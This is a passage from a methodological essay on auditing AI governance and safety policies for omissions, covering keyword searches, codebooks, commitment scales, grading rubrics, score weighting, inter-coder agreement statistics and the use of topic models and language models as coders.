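Rigley and colleagues describe Owe and Baum's work as a qualitative review, which is less likely to miss synonyms than a plain word search. But the result depends heavily on how reviewers define what counts, as two similar studies show. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, looked only for discussion of animals and found it in 1 of 72 AI ethics statements, the Serbian government's. Rigley and colleagues looked for any concern for nonhumans, practical or moral, anywhere in 146 standards and found it in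 26%. They called their criterion generous.

These studies put the share of documents that consider nonhumans at about 1%, 10% or 26%. Some of the difference may arise because the studies covered different documents, since Rigley and colleagues drew on Jobin's survey but added documents from an online inventory. But if all 84 of Jobin's documents had carried over and the definition had stayed the same, nearly half of the 62 additions would have had to include nonhumans to reach 26%. The looser definition seems more likely to explain most of the gap.

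Owe and Baum's main conclusion would hold even if they had read the documents fairly carelessly, because so few documents consider nonhumans. If they had found only 44% of the relevant sets of principles, as in the constructed example, there would be 18 such sets instead of 8, and 66 of the 76 reported omissions would still be correct.

Rigley and colleagues came closer to a pure keyword audit when they counted "human-centred" standards. A standard qualified only if its writers used that term or an equivalent phrase, and 27% did. This rule suited their aim of finding explicit commitments with as little subjective judgement as possible. But all 146 standards included some concern for humans, so the missing phrase in the other 73% did not mean that their writers did not care about humans.

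### A search of laws in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026) has unusually careful rules for reporting that a search found nothing. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in places with no frontier developer, including Brazil, Kenya and the European Union. They searched for the same terms everywhere, in the language of the source, whether or not they expected to find anything. The terms covered general-purpose AI, systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions on certain uses or capabilities, and the reporting of serious incidents.

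Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" when a jurisdiction passed two checks and they had still found nothing on a subject. They had to examine every type of source on their list, such as official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, and an outside expert had to review their results without naming anything they had missed. If they could not finish the search, they recorded "coverage uncertain". They stress that even a confirmed absence does not prove that no such rule exists anywhere in a jurisdiction's law.

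They also had rules for laws whose wording did not match their subject. A law that used "generative AI" without defining it did not count as defining general-purpose AI. A law that used no such terms could still count if it targeted a specific harm, such as AI voice cloning, and explicitly extended its rules to AI-generated material.

Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on loss of control and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before they checked whether a law was specific to general-purpose AI. Checking for specificity first tended to exclude broadly worded laws before anyone reached the relevant provision.

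They found at least one provision on each of the four subjects in 11 of the 20 jurisdictions. Only 5 of these had more than one provision on every subject, so the other 6 appear to have full coverage only because of a single provision on at least one subject.

### Why counting mentions does not help much

When a keyword search counts how often a word appears, it is easy to treat the count as a measure of importance. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, studied eight EU documents with a topic model, which groups passages with similar language. Two of the least-mentioned themes, environmental impacts and the future of work, became less common after the EU passed its AI Act, which they interpret as waning attention.

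That may be right, but the type of document also changed. Half of the eight are broad advice from an expert group in 2019 and 2020. The documents published after the Act include guidelines on prohibited practices and on which general-purpose models the rules cover, topics that give little reason to discuss jobs. This pattern could therefore appear even if the EU cares about employment as much as before.

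Counts are an even weaker measure of commitment. A company that writes once that it will stop training if a model passes a threshold has promised more than one that writes ten times that it may consider a pause. Where a word appears also matters. Coghlan and colleagues found that the engineering association IEEE mentions animals in the introduction to its roughly 250-page guidelines but not in the ethical principles. Rigley and colleagues warn that their counts do not necessarily show how much weight a standard gives to a theme.

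### When a missing word is good evidence

Keyword audits work well as an easy first pass. The hits show a researcher where to start reading, and a search across several hundred documents can show which ones need the most attention. A search can also quickly confirm that a company has deleted a particular word from a new version of its policy.

A missing word is strong evidence of an omission only when the word has no substitute, and names and numbers come closest to having none. If the number 31000 appears nowhere in a framework's searchable text, the company has not cited the risk-management standard ISO 31000 by number there. The absence of the phrase "risk management" does not show that a framework omits risk management, because a company can describe the whole process in other words.

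Even names and numbers can appear in different forms. METR was called ARC Evals until late 2023, so a search for its current name will miss references in older policies. California's threshold of 10^26 operations may appear as "1e26", "10 to the power of 26", or "1026" if the text extraction software dropped the superscript.

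## Coding schemes, scores and agreement between coders

A keyword search can find a paragraph about outside audits, but someone still has to decide whether the company promised an audit or only praised the idea. Coders make these decisions using the written rules in a codebook. If the rules are good, two coders who read the same paragraph separately will usually reach the same answer.

### Writing a codebook

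Researchers first choose the unit of text to code. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) divides part of UNICEF's guidance on AI and children into 353 units of about a sentence each. Sentences are easy to compare, but a company can make a promise in one sentence and qualify it in the next. A missing item has no sentence to code, so a study of omissions usually needs a larger unit, such as one document paired with one item on the reference list. Researchers can then use sentences from the document as evidence for the code.

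Each code then needs a definition, clear examples and some borderline cases with the right answer. An invented entry for "independent audit" might read:

- **Definition:** people from outside the company examine whether it follows its framework.
- **Counts:** "An accounting firm will review our compliance every year."
- **Does not count:** a reward for users who report bugs.
- **Borderline:** a government institute tests a model before release. Code this as outside testing, because the institute examines the model and not the company's compliance.

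Loose definitions let companies earn credit for saying very little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard of what AI companies disclose, used to award a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. To avoid rewarding descriptions as broad as "text generation", *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) requires a list of the capabilities that a company specifically optimised after a model's initial training. Only 9 of the 100 indicators are unchanged from the previous edition, which makes it hard to compare a company's 2025 score with its earlier ones.

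A codebook for finding omissions also has to record why an item scored zero. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. A company got 1 if its public documents showed that it had kept a given part of a promise, and 0 otherwise. The same 0 could mean that the researchers found no relevant document, or that they found one with too little evidence in it.

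Wang and colleagues also had no code for "not applicable", so companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking audio and images. The average score on that promise was 92.2%, but 83.9% for the eight companies that make such models.

Some codebooks include a rule for cases where coders are unsure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) scores research papers 0, 1 or 2 on eight principles, and its rule is to prefer the lower score unless a paper explicitly meets the criterion. Such a rule makes coders more consistent, but in a study of omissions it also increases the number of omissions recorded, so readers need to know about it.

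Coders then pilot the rules on a few texts to find out where they disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) piloted its rules on 30 conversations that had been set aside. Agreement on one code fell below the minimum fixed in advance. The revised rules required a word-for-word quotation for the more favourable code, set a default for ambiguous cases and added a code for borderline ones. Agreement on the full set then passed the minimum.

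It is best to test revised rules on new texts, because coders may remember what they decided about the old ones. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), one of three codes failed its first check against human coding, with an agreement score of 0.417, below the minimum of 0.67 the researchers had set. It passed with 0.772 on fresh items, but there were only 24 of them, so the second score is not very precise. Once the rules are stable, at least two people code the texts without seeing each other's answers.

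### A scale from mention to checkable commitment

A yes-or-no code treats "we may consider a pause" and "we will pause" as the same. The scale below separates them. The examples are invented.

| Level | What the wording does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Absent | Nothing on the subject | |
| 1. Mention | Names a practice without saying that the company will follow it | "Outside testing can improve safety." |
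| 2. Intention | Expresses a hope, an expectation or a possibility | "We may consider outside testing." |
| 3. Firm commitment | Promises an action but leaves open what would fulfil the promise | "We will arrange appropriate outside testing." |
| 4. Checkable commitment | Gives a number, date or specific act, so that someone with the records could tell whether the company kept its word | "An outside firm will test every new model before release." |

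Wording too vague to check counts as an omission, so levels 0 to 3 are all omissions, and the line between levels 3 and 4 matters most.

That line can be hard to draw. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the promise "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". These protections include security controls and filters for dangerous requests. "We will" rules out levels 1 and 2. The sentence also requires filters at least as robust as the company's first version, but it gives no measure of robustness, so I would code it as 3.

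Another coder might choose 4, because Anthropic would clearly break the promise if it removed the filters altogether. A codebook could settle this by reserving level 4 for wording that makes it clear whether a promise has been broken in ordinary cases as well as extreme ones.

In the same row of the policy, Anthropic writes that it expects to meet a recommended standard for the whole industry but cannot guarantee it, which scores a 2. Anthropic promises the safeguards but only expects them to be enough, so the reference list should have one item for the safeguards and another for whether they will be enough. With a single item for both, a coder would have to choose between a 2 and a 3.

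Level 4 describes the wording of a promise, not how much outsiders can see. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that it once finished them three days late. It then clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months. The rule was exact enough for Anthropic to know that it had missed the deadline, but the public learned this only because the company disclosed it.

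Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, used a different scale, coding whether sentences in OpenAI's framework allow, encourage, request or demand an action, from weakest to strongest. One sentence lets OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its safety group's recommendations. Coggins and colleagues coded it as allowing the leaders to reject them, which few readers would dispute.

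In another sentence, OpenAI drops the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its safety work in practice. Coggins and colleagues coded the sentence as encouraging the release of models with medium capabilities for severe harm. It does not mention release, so a second coder might well have disagreed.

They found that the framework requires nothing, partly because a PDF file cannot force anyone to act. By that reasoning, no voluntary policy could reach the top of the scale, so the top level is of little use for comparing companies.

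### A rubric with grades from A to F

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks on seven criteria, with 21 more specific indicators to guide the graders.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | How likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it |
| | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty, for example through safety margins |
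| Adherence | Feasibility | How difficult the commitments are to meet |
| | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them |
| | Empowerment | Whether the responsible staff have enough resources and autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
| | External scrutiny | Whether outsiders review the framework and audit its use |

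Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means that the framework fully satisfies the criterion, any further improvement would be marginal, and the effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means that the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement. A D means that it partially satisfies the criterion and needs major improvement, and an F means that it fails completely. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart, and graders do seem likely to interpret "the core" and "partially" differently.

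"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to use its rubric. Researchers could survey independent experts, ideally more than 20. They could run a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, read each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them and then revise their grades. Auditors with access to confidential information could also grade a framework. Audits would help most with criteria such as feasibility and empowerment, since readers can't tell from a published policy whether the safety team has enough staff.

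The rubric is less useful for finding omissions than for judging overall quality. Only one indicator, comprehensiveness, directly measures whether a framework leaves out key information, such as the pass mark for a test. A D for robustness could mean that the safety margins are missing or too small. Checklists like those Stelling and colleagues wrote for their 65 criteria make it easier to tell which.

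### How weights decide rankings

Alaga and colleagues do not weight the criteria and advise against a single overall grade. They point out that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for every other criterion would not deserve praise. If A is worth 5 points and F is worth 0, that framework's average would be about 3.6, between a B and a C.

Weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose firm A scores 60 on one criterion and 20 on another, while firm B scores 30 and 45. With equal weights, firm A leads by 40 to 37.5. If the second criterion counts double, firm B leads by 40 to 33.3:

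Firm A: (60 + 2 × 20) / 3 = 33.3

Firm B: (30 + 2 × 45) / 3 = 40

Firm B ranks first if the second criterion has more than 1.2 times the weight of the first. Few researchers could justify choosing a weight of 1 over 1.2, so this ranking means very little.

Real rankings can be just as sensitive to weighting. Stelling and colleagues gave their four groups of criteria equal weight, which put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. Doubling the weight of risk analysis, where OpenAI did better, would put OpenAI slightly ahead.

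Alaga and colleagues suggest that graders who want a total could multiply the three weighted category scores instead of adding them. A very low score in one category then greatly reduces the total, as it probably should. But their formula multiplies each score by its weight, so every company's total is multiplied by the same number and the weights cannot affect the ranking. In the example above, firm B would lead by 1,350 to 1,200 before weighting, and in the same proportion after any weighting. Researchers who want weights to matter in a product have to use them as exponents.

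Researchers should publish the score for each criterion so that readers can try other weights. Readers cannot do this for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), where each expert reviewer decides how much each indicator matters.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the number of items on which two coders agree, divided by the number of items they both coded. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

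κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

To find *C*, researchers count how often each coder used each code, then calculate how often the two coders would match if they assigned codes at random at those rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. If *D* is the observed disagreement and *E* is the disagreement expected by chance, then

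α = 1 − *D* / *E*.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends alpha for studies with more than two coders, ordered scales or missing data.

*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) gives Krippendorff's cut-offs as 0.800 for reliable results and 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Many researchers judge kappa by a more generous scale from Landis and Koch, which *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) lists: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Both sets are conventions. A score of 0.65 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but too low for even a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's cut-offs.

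### How 92% agreement can be poor

Suppose two coders check 100 items and mark each as present in a framework or absent from it.

| | Coder 2: present | Coder 2: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: present** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Coder 1: absent** | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 92 of the 100 items, so percentage agreement is 92%. But each coder marked 94% of items absent, so by chance they would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.7% of items. Kappa is therefore (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, which is only "fair". Alpha is also about 0.29.

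The same 92% agreement can be much better evidence when the codes are more evenly spread. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two coders agreed on 81 of 88 judgements about AI benchmarks (92%), and kappa was 0.85. Chance alone would have produced agreement on only about half of them.

Coders often have high agreement but a low kappa. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes this as an artefact of one common category, not necessarily a sign of poor coding. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Coders agreed on over 85% of the labels in each set, yet alpha was below 0.45.

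In the worked case, though, the low kappa reflects a real problem, because the coders seldom agree on when a framework covers something. Researchers can see this by calculating agreement separately for each code, doubling the number of items on which both coders used the code and dividing by the total number of times they used it. Agreement is 96% (180 / 188) for "absent" but only 33% (4 / 12) for "present".

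How much the eight disputes matter depends on the claim. The framework has 98 omissions if "absent" is right in all eight, and 90 if "present" is. Either way, the researcher can safely report that most of the items are missing. But the framework could cover anywhere from 2 to 10 items, and a report that it lacks one of the disputed items could easily be a false absence. A study that names companies for particular omissions therefore needs good agreement on "present", even though its findings are about absence.

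The unit of text also affects the figures. If the researchers add 900 paragraphs from an unrelated appendix and both coders mark all of them "absent", percentage agreement rises to 99.2%, kappa rises only to 0.33, and agreement on "present" stays at 33%.

When a code is rare, a single label can change kappa a lot. If one coder changed one disputed item from absent to present, kappa in the original example would rise from 0.29 to 0.42. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.00 for a code that occurred three times in the test sample and 1.00 for a code that occurred once. With so few occurrences, neither value is much evidence of how reliably the coders applied the code.

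A better test includes more of the rare cases. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied a type of claim found in 5.7% of posts, so a random sample of 100 would have contained about six. Its test sample instead had equal numbers of posts with and without the claim, as judged by the first coder. If the coders in the worked case took a test like this and coded the same way as before, kappa would still be 0.29, but one changed label would move it by only about 0.02. But kappa from a balanced sample can differ from kappa for the whole corpus, so researchers should say which one they are reporting.

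*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* uses a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the same weighting on the five-level scale above, a disagreement between 3 and 4 would count one-sixteenth as much as one between 0 and 4. Weighted kappa could then be high even if the coders kept disagreeing about which promises are checkable. Researchers can catch this by also calculating agreement on whether each promise is at level 4 or below it.

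### Independent coding and scoring by consensus

Some teams discuss texts until they agree, without measuring how much they agreed before the discussion. For *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), two researchers coded ten items, compared their answers and helped revise the rules. The team then divided all the items among its members, and a second person checked the coding of each item. Discussion can correct careless mistakes and bring in expertise that one coder lacks. But coders may defer to the most senior or confident person. Alaga and colleagues warn that participants in a Delphi study may move towards the views of "leading" experts instead of the views with the strongest reasons behind them.

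Checking someone else's codes is also a weak safeguard against false absences. If the first coder marks an item present, the checker can read the quoted passage and decide whether it fits, but checking an item marked absent means searching the whole document again, and a busy checker will probably accept the absence instead.

*Agonistic Image Generation* used joint review for every passage with one of its less common codes, and acknowledges that this reduced false positives but not false negatives. A study of omissions needs to catch false negatives, so the second reader should spend most of the time on items marked absent.

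Teams can get the benefits of both methods by coding independently, recording their agreement and only then discussing disputes. Wang and colleagues did this and found that vague wording in the White House promises was a main cause of disagreement. If two careful readers with a clear codebook can't agree on whether a sentence is a promise, the company probably hasn't made a clear one, and the dispute is worth reporting as a finding.

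### Which comparisons publish their agreement

Major comparisons of AI companies differ widely in what they publish about agreement between coders. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record, beginning with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and continuing with *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024).

| Study | Who scored | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|
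| *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023 edition) | Two independent scorers, then discussion | 85.2%, kappa 0.67 |
| *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Two independent scorers, then discussion | 85.3% |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Two independent scorers, then discussion | 89.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Two independent scorers, then discussion | 75.6% |
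| Stelling and colleagues | One scorer for each criterion, then two reviewers | None |
| Future of Life Institute | Expert panel of seven, grades averaged | None |
| Coggins and colleagues | No second coder described | None |

Only the 2023 index reports a kappa, but readers can estimate some of the others. Companies in the 2025 index had initial scores averaging about 31 out of 100, and if both scorers awarded points at about that rate, kappa was roughly 0.75.

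With only two possible scores, the 75.6% that Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement" gives a kappa of at most 0.54, which is only moderate on the Landis and Koch scale.

Stelling and colleagues reviewed their scores until disagreements were minimal, so they have no second, independent set of scores from which to calculate agreement. Readers can still check each score against the published quotations and reasoning. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven graders gave a C or some gave As and others Fs.

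*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* advises against agreement statistics where the researcher's own interpretation is the method, but recommends them for work with a codebook. Coggins and colleagues describe their method as replicable, and a second coder could have tested that claim.

Even excellent agreement does not show that the codes are right. *TACT* (2026), a guide to coding with a panel of AI models, warns that coders can agree on the wrong code and that alpha may not reveal it. The risk is greater with omissions, because two people who read the same incomplete set of documents will agree that something is missing even if it appears in a document neither of them read.

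The scorers of the 2025 index disagreed on about 11 of the 100 indicators per company. After settling these disagreements, they sent the results to the companies, whose replies raised the average score by nearly 10 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. Some of the increase came from information that companies newly disclosed, so not every changed score had been a false absence. But the scorers could not have used any agreement statistic to identify which of their zeros would change.

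## Using language models and topic models as readers

Two people would need months to code a thousand laws by hand, so researchers increasingly use software instead. A topic model groups passages without a reference list. A language model can apply a codebook, as a human coder does, so researchers can use it to identify missing items. They have seldom measured how often it wrongly marks an item as missing.

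### What a topic model does

Golpayegani and colleagues used a topic model called BERTopic on their eight EU documents. They extracted the text from each PDF and split it into sentences. BERTopic turned every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then grouped sentences with similar embeddings and picked out the words most typical of each group. The output is a set of word lists, which people have to interpret.

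The eight documents produced 227 groups. Two of the researchers named the groups separately, compared their names and settled on 100 themes, with at most three per group. About 14% of the groups made too little sense to name. If a document's only sentences on a subject were in one of those groups, the subject did not appear in the results.

As a check, a legal researcher coded two of the documents by hand and found 59 themes in the AI Act and 52 in a set of ethics guidelines. Golpayegani and colleagues judged BERTopic more accurate than an older topic model, but they do not report its recall, the share of the hand-coded themes it found. Recall is the most useful figure for anyone looking for omissions.

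A topic model can't identify what a document lacks, because it only groups the text that is there. A researcher can compare the groups with a reference list of subjects afterwards, but a subject without its own group may still appear in the document. For example, a company can promise a whistleblower hotline in one sentence, but BERTopic by default needs at least ten similar passages to form a group. It would leave that sentence ungrouped or put it with sentences about something else, such as staff training.

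Running many documents through one model works better. Suppose a researcher pools the paragraphs of twelve companies' safety frameworks, and the model groups together paragraphs about whistleblowing from eleven of them. The twelfth framework is then worth checking for an omission. The other eleven in effect serve as the reference list, and like any list drawn from peers, it misses topics that all of them omit.

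### Privacy policies and the first scored omissions

Researchers automated the detection of omissions in privacy policies before they tried it on AI policies. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, specifies what a company must tell people about their data, such as who controls it and how to complain, so researchers already had a list to check policies against. In *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies*, Amaral, Abualhaija and colleagues (2021) turned the law's provisions into completeness criteria. They trained software to recognise sentences containing each kind of required information, and the software reported a violation when any was missing.

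They tested the software on 48 policies it had not seen, which contained 334 violations according to the expert labels. It found 300 of them and raised 23 false alarms, giving a recall of 90% and a precision of 93%. These figures measure how well the software detects omissions, whereas most later studies report only how well a model labels passages that are present.

The task was easier than checking a safety framework because the researchers had collected 234 policies, all from the investment fund industry, where companies use similar wording. Only a few dozen companies have published a safety framework, which is too few to train software in this way. A language model doesn't need this training because a researcher can put the codebook in the prompt.

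### How a language model codes a document

*Unmitigated?* (2026) examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. Researchers gave a language model one passage at a time, and the model first classified whether the passage acknowledged a risk from AI. If it did, the model chose one or more of the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository's taxonomy, copied out a supporting quotation and rated its confidence. The rules excluded the views of outsiders, such as shareholders, and general worries, such as those about privacy, that were not explicitly linked to AI.

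People then independently coded a random sample of passages. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and each person, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of people. The model therefore did at least as well as another human coder would have, though agreement between the human coders was not very high.

Finally, a person checked the model's labels for each risk and company against the quotations and the original PDFs, and decided whether the company had acknowledged the risk. Like any check of another coder's labels, this catches misread passages more reliably than overlooked ones.

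Good agreement on passages can also hide poor results for whole documents. Suppose a model wrongly labels only 1% of irrelevant passages as about whistleblowers. A framework with 200 passages and nothing on whistleblowers then has an 87% chance of getting at least one false label (1 − 0.99^200). Unless a person checks the labels, the analysis will usually miss the omission.

Overlooked passages can make a covered subject seem absent. If the model recognises each relevant passage 80% of the time, a subject covered in only one passage has a 20% chance of being wrongly reported as missing. For a subject covered in three passages, the chance is below 1%. This assumes that the model's errors are independent, which is optimistic, since a model that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again. Even so, a researcher who can check only some of the reported omissions should start with practices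 that companies tend to mention only once.

Splitting a document can also separate a promise from its exception. Giving the model the whole document avoids this, but the model may then overlook a single sentence among a hundred pages. Researchers can do both and have a person check the text wherever the answers differ.

### The Governance Mapping Project

The largest published attempt to label AI policies in this way uses AGORA, the archive that holds the copy of SB 53. AGORA contained several hundred documents when it opened in July 2024, according to *Introducing AGORA*. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also runs the AI Risk Repository, labeled the whole archive with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

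CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team then selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to label more than 950 documents. The total had passed 1,000 by the April 2026 update.

The model scores how far each document covers each of the 24 risks, as well as industries and other categories. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, a study of federal documents built on these labels, reproduce the scale:

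| Score | Meaning for a risk |
|---|---|
| 1. None | The document does not mention the risk |
| 2. Minimal | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures |
| 3. Good | Explicit measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more |

A document has to address the risk itself to score a 2 or 3. One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning that rules and oversight do not keep up with AI. A law that creates an oversight board does not count as covering this risk unless it describes how the board might fail.

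The model did not make this distinction reliably. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* listed governance failure among the most-covered risks but warned that the model did not interpret the term well enough for that result to be reliable. The Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* analysis describes a broader bias, in which the model overstates risk coverage in documents that contain governance-related language.

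The model tended to give too much credit for coverage, which hides omissions, so the project's findings of low coverage are more believable than its findings of high coverage. AI welfare and the risks of interacting AI systems ranked lowest despite this tendency. A stricter reader would probably have found even less coverage of them, unless the model also overlooked relevant passages.

Little evidence has been published on how closely the model's labels match those of human reviewers. CSET's summary and the paper by Hung and colleagues both mention the comparison, but neither gives an agreement figure. The comparison covered 24 risks in six documents, or 144 judgements, but six documents cannot represent the variety of a thousand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way and uses spot checks in the meantime. Hung and colleagues call for more extensive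 validation and for ways to carry the uncertainty in the labels through to the results.

Errors can also come from the codebook. In their appendix, Hung and colleagues print the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks and weapons under each other's headings. This may be only a slip in the appendix. But if the prompt contained the same mix-up, the model could have followed either the headings or the definitions, whereas a human coder would probably have asked which was right. The counts for those two risks would then need checking before anyone could trust them.

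### An instrument that compares meanings

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to score policies, without asking a language model for a judgement. They chose 91 policies, mostly from the United States, and split each into 200-word chunks that overlapped by 50 words. They wrote definitions of 31 policy elements, such as third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Their software measured how close each chunk was in meaning to each definition, and a policy's score for an element came from its closest chunk. They then used weighted sets of elements to calculate scores for five broad aims, including safety and national security.

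Seventy-three of the 91 policies (80%) scored highest on the aim under which the researchers had already filed them. This is a fairly weak test, because the same 91 policies had helped shape the definitions and weights. The 20 policies filed under safety scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3). Carvão and colleagues attribute this to real overlap, since both sets of elements include cybersecurity.

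Carvão and colleagues next ran the instrument on 883 AGORA documents and spot-checked the results against AGORA's subject tags. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 assigned broadly similar numbers of documents to three of the five aims, but differed from the instrument over which documents belonged under safety and which under national security. The researchers do not report how often human coders agreed with the instrument's scores.

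Carvão and colleagues designed the instrument to show what a policy emphasises, and it would be hard to use for finding omissions. Most of its scores fall between 40 and 65 and none are close to zero, so there is no obvious score below which an element counts as missing. They acknowledge that the scores also do not distinguish between requiring something and exempting companies from it. A law stating that "developers need not arrange third-party audits" could score well on audits.

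The commercial language models had the opposite problem. Carvão and colleagues gave six of them the same list of elements and asked for scores from 0 to 100. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both gave antitrust 100, while the instrument gave it 50. For industrial policy, Gemini gave 2.5 and Grok gave 0, while the instrument gave 39. A researcher using Grok would report that the law contains no industrial policy.

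Carvão and colleagues conclude that the commercial models detect only a law's main subject and miss its secondary provisions. They may be right, but their instrument gives middling scores to almost everything, partly because embeddings tend to produce similarity scores in a narrow range. Their comparison also has no human answer key, so someone would have to read the law to tell whether a score of zero is a missed passage or a real omission.

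### Quotations, prompts and second opinions

Language models sometimes invent evidence, which can hide an omission by making an item look covered. If the model has to give a quotation with every "present" code, a short program can search the document for each quotation and flag any it can't find. The program should ignore line breaks and hyphens, or it will also flag real quotations that the PDF software has broken up. A person still has to read the quotations that pass, because a real sentence may have little to do with the item.

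When the model assigns an "absent" code, researchers can ask it for the closest passage it rejected and the reason. Reading that passage is quick and can show that the model applied the definition too strictly, but it doesn't help if the model overlooked the right passage.

Results also change with the model and the prompt. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of eight models on ten AI incident reports that two experts had also classified. When asked for each incident's risk level under the EU AI Act, four models agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict.

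The team then asked one of the eight, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' explanations for their ratings and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added to the prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two experts on all five classifications in the test. But the team had written and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the prompt may work less well on new ones. They plan to hold back a fresh set of incidents for the next study.

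The same prompt can produce different answers. When the team ran each model three times on the same reports, Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent on average and Haiku 4.5 was 69% consistent. If Opus were equally consistent in a study with 780 judgements, like the one by Stelling and colleagues, about 47 of them could change from one run to the next. That might be enough to reorder companies whose scores are a point apart.

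Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model is not an independent check on the first. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), three models and a group of expert scientists judged comments from peer reviews of scientific papers. Pairs of models scored 0.83 to 0.88 for agreement on whether a comment was significant, using AC1, a measure that corrects for chance as kappa does. A model and a human expert scored only 0.43 to 0.55, and two human experts scored 0.44.

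The models apparently shared a standard that differed from the experts'. The data cannot show which standard is closer to the truth, so the models' might be better. But agreement among three models that an item is absent is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people who searched separately. Disagreement between models is more useful, because it shows a human coder where to look first.

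### When wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions

A study's conclusion can still be right despite a fair number of wrong labels if it doesn't depend on them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens in social science. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models, used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, and checked whether each result matched the one from human labels.

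About one in three conclusions was wrong with the strongest models, and about half were wrong with small models. More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but even very accurate ones led to some. Conclusions were most likely to be wrong when the differences between groups were small. This probably applies to policy studies too, so a finding that companies mention cyberattacks far more often than AI welfare is more reliable than a finding that one company omits slightly more than another.

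The models that Baumann and colleagues used are old, and newer ones should do better. The 2026 tests on company documents and incident reports are encouraging, but they measure agreement on labels. Nobody has yet repeated the larger experiment on AI policies.

Baumann and colleagues also found that a researcher could make almost any result look statistically significant by trying a few models and rewording the prompt. A campaign group that wants a company to look careless, or a company that wants to look thorough, could do this without inventing anything. Researchers can guard against it by fixing the model and prompt before they see the results, and by publishing any other models and prompts they tried.

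### Correcting for known error rates

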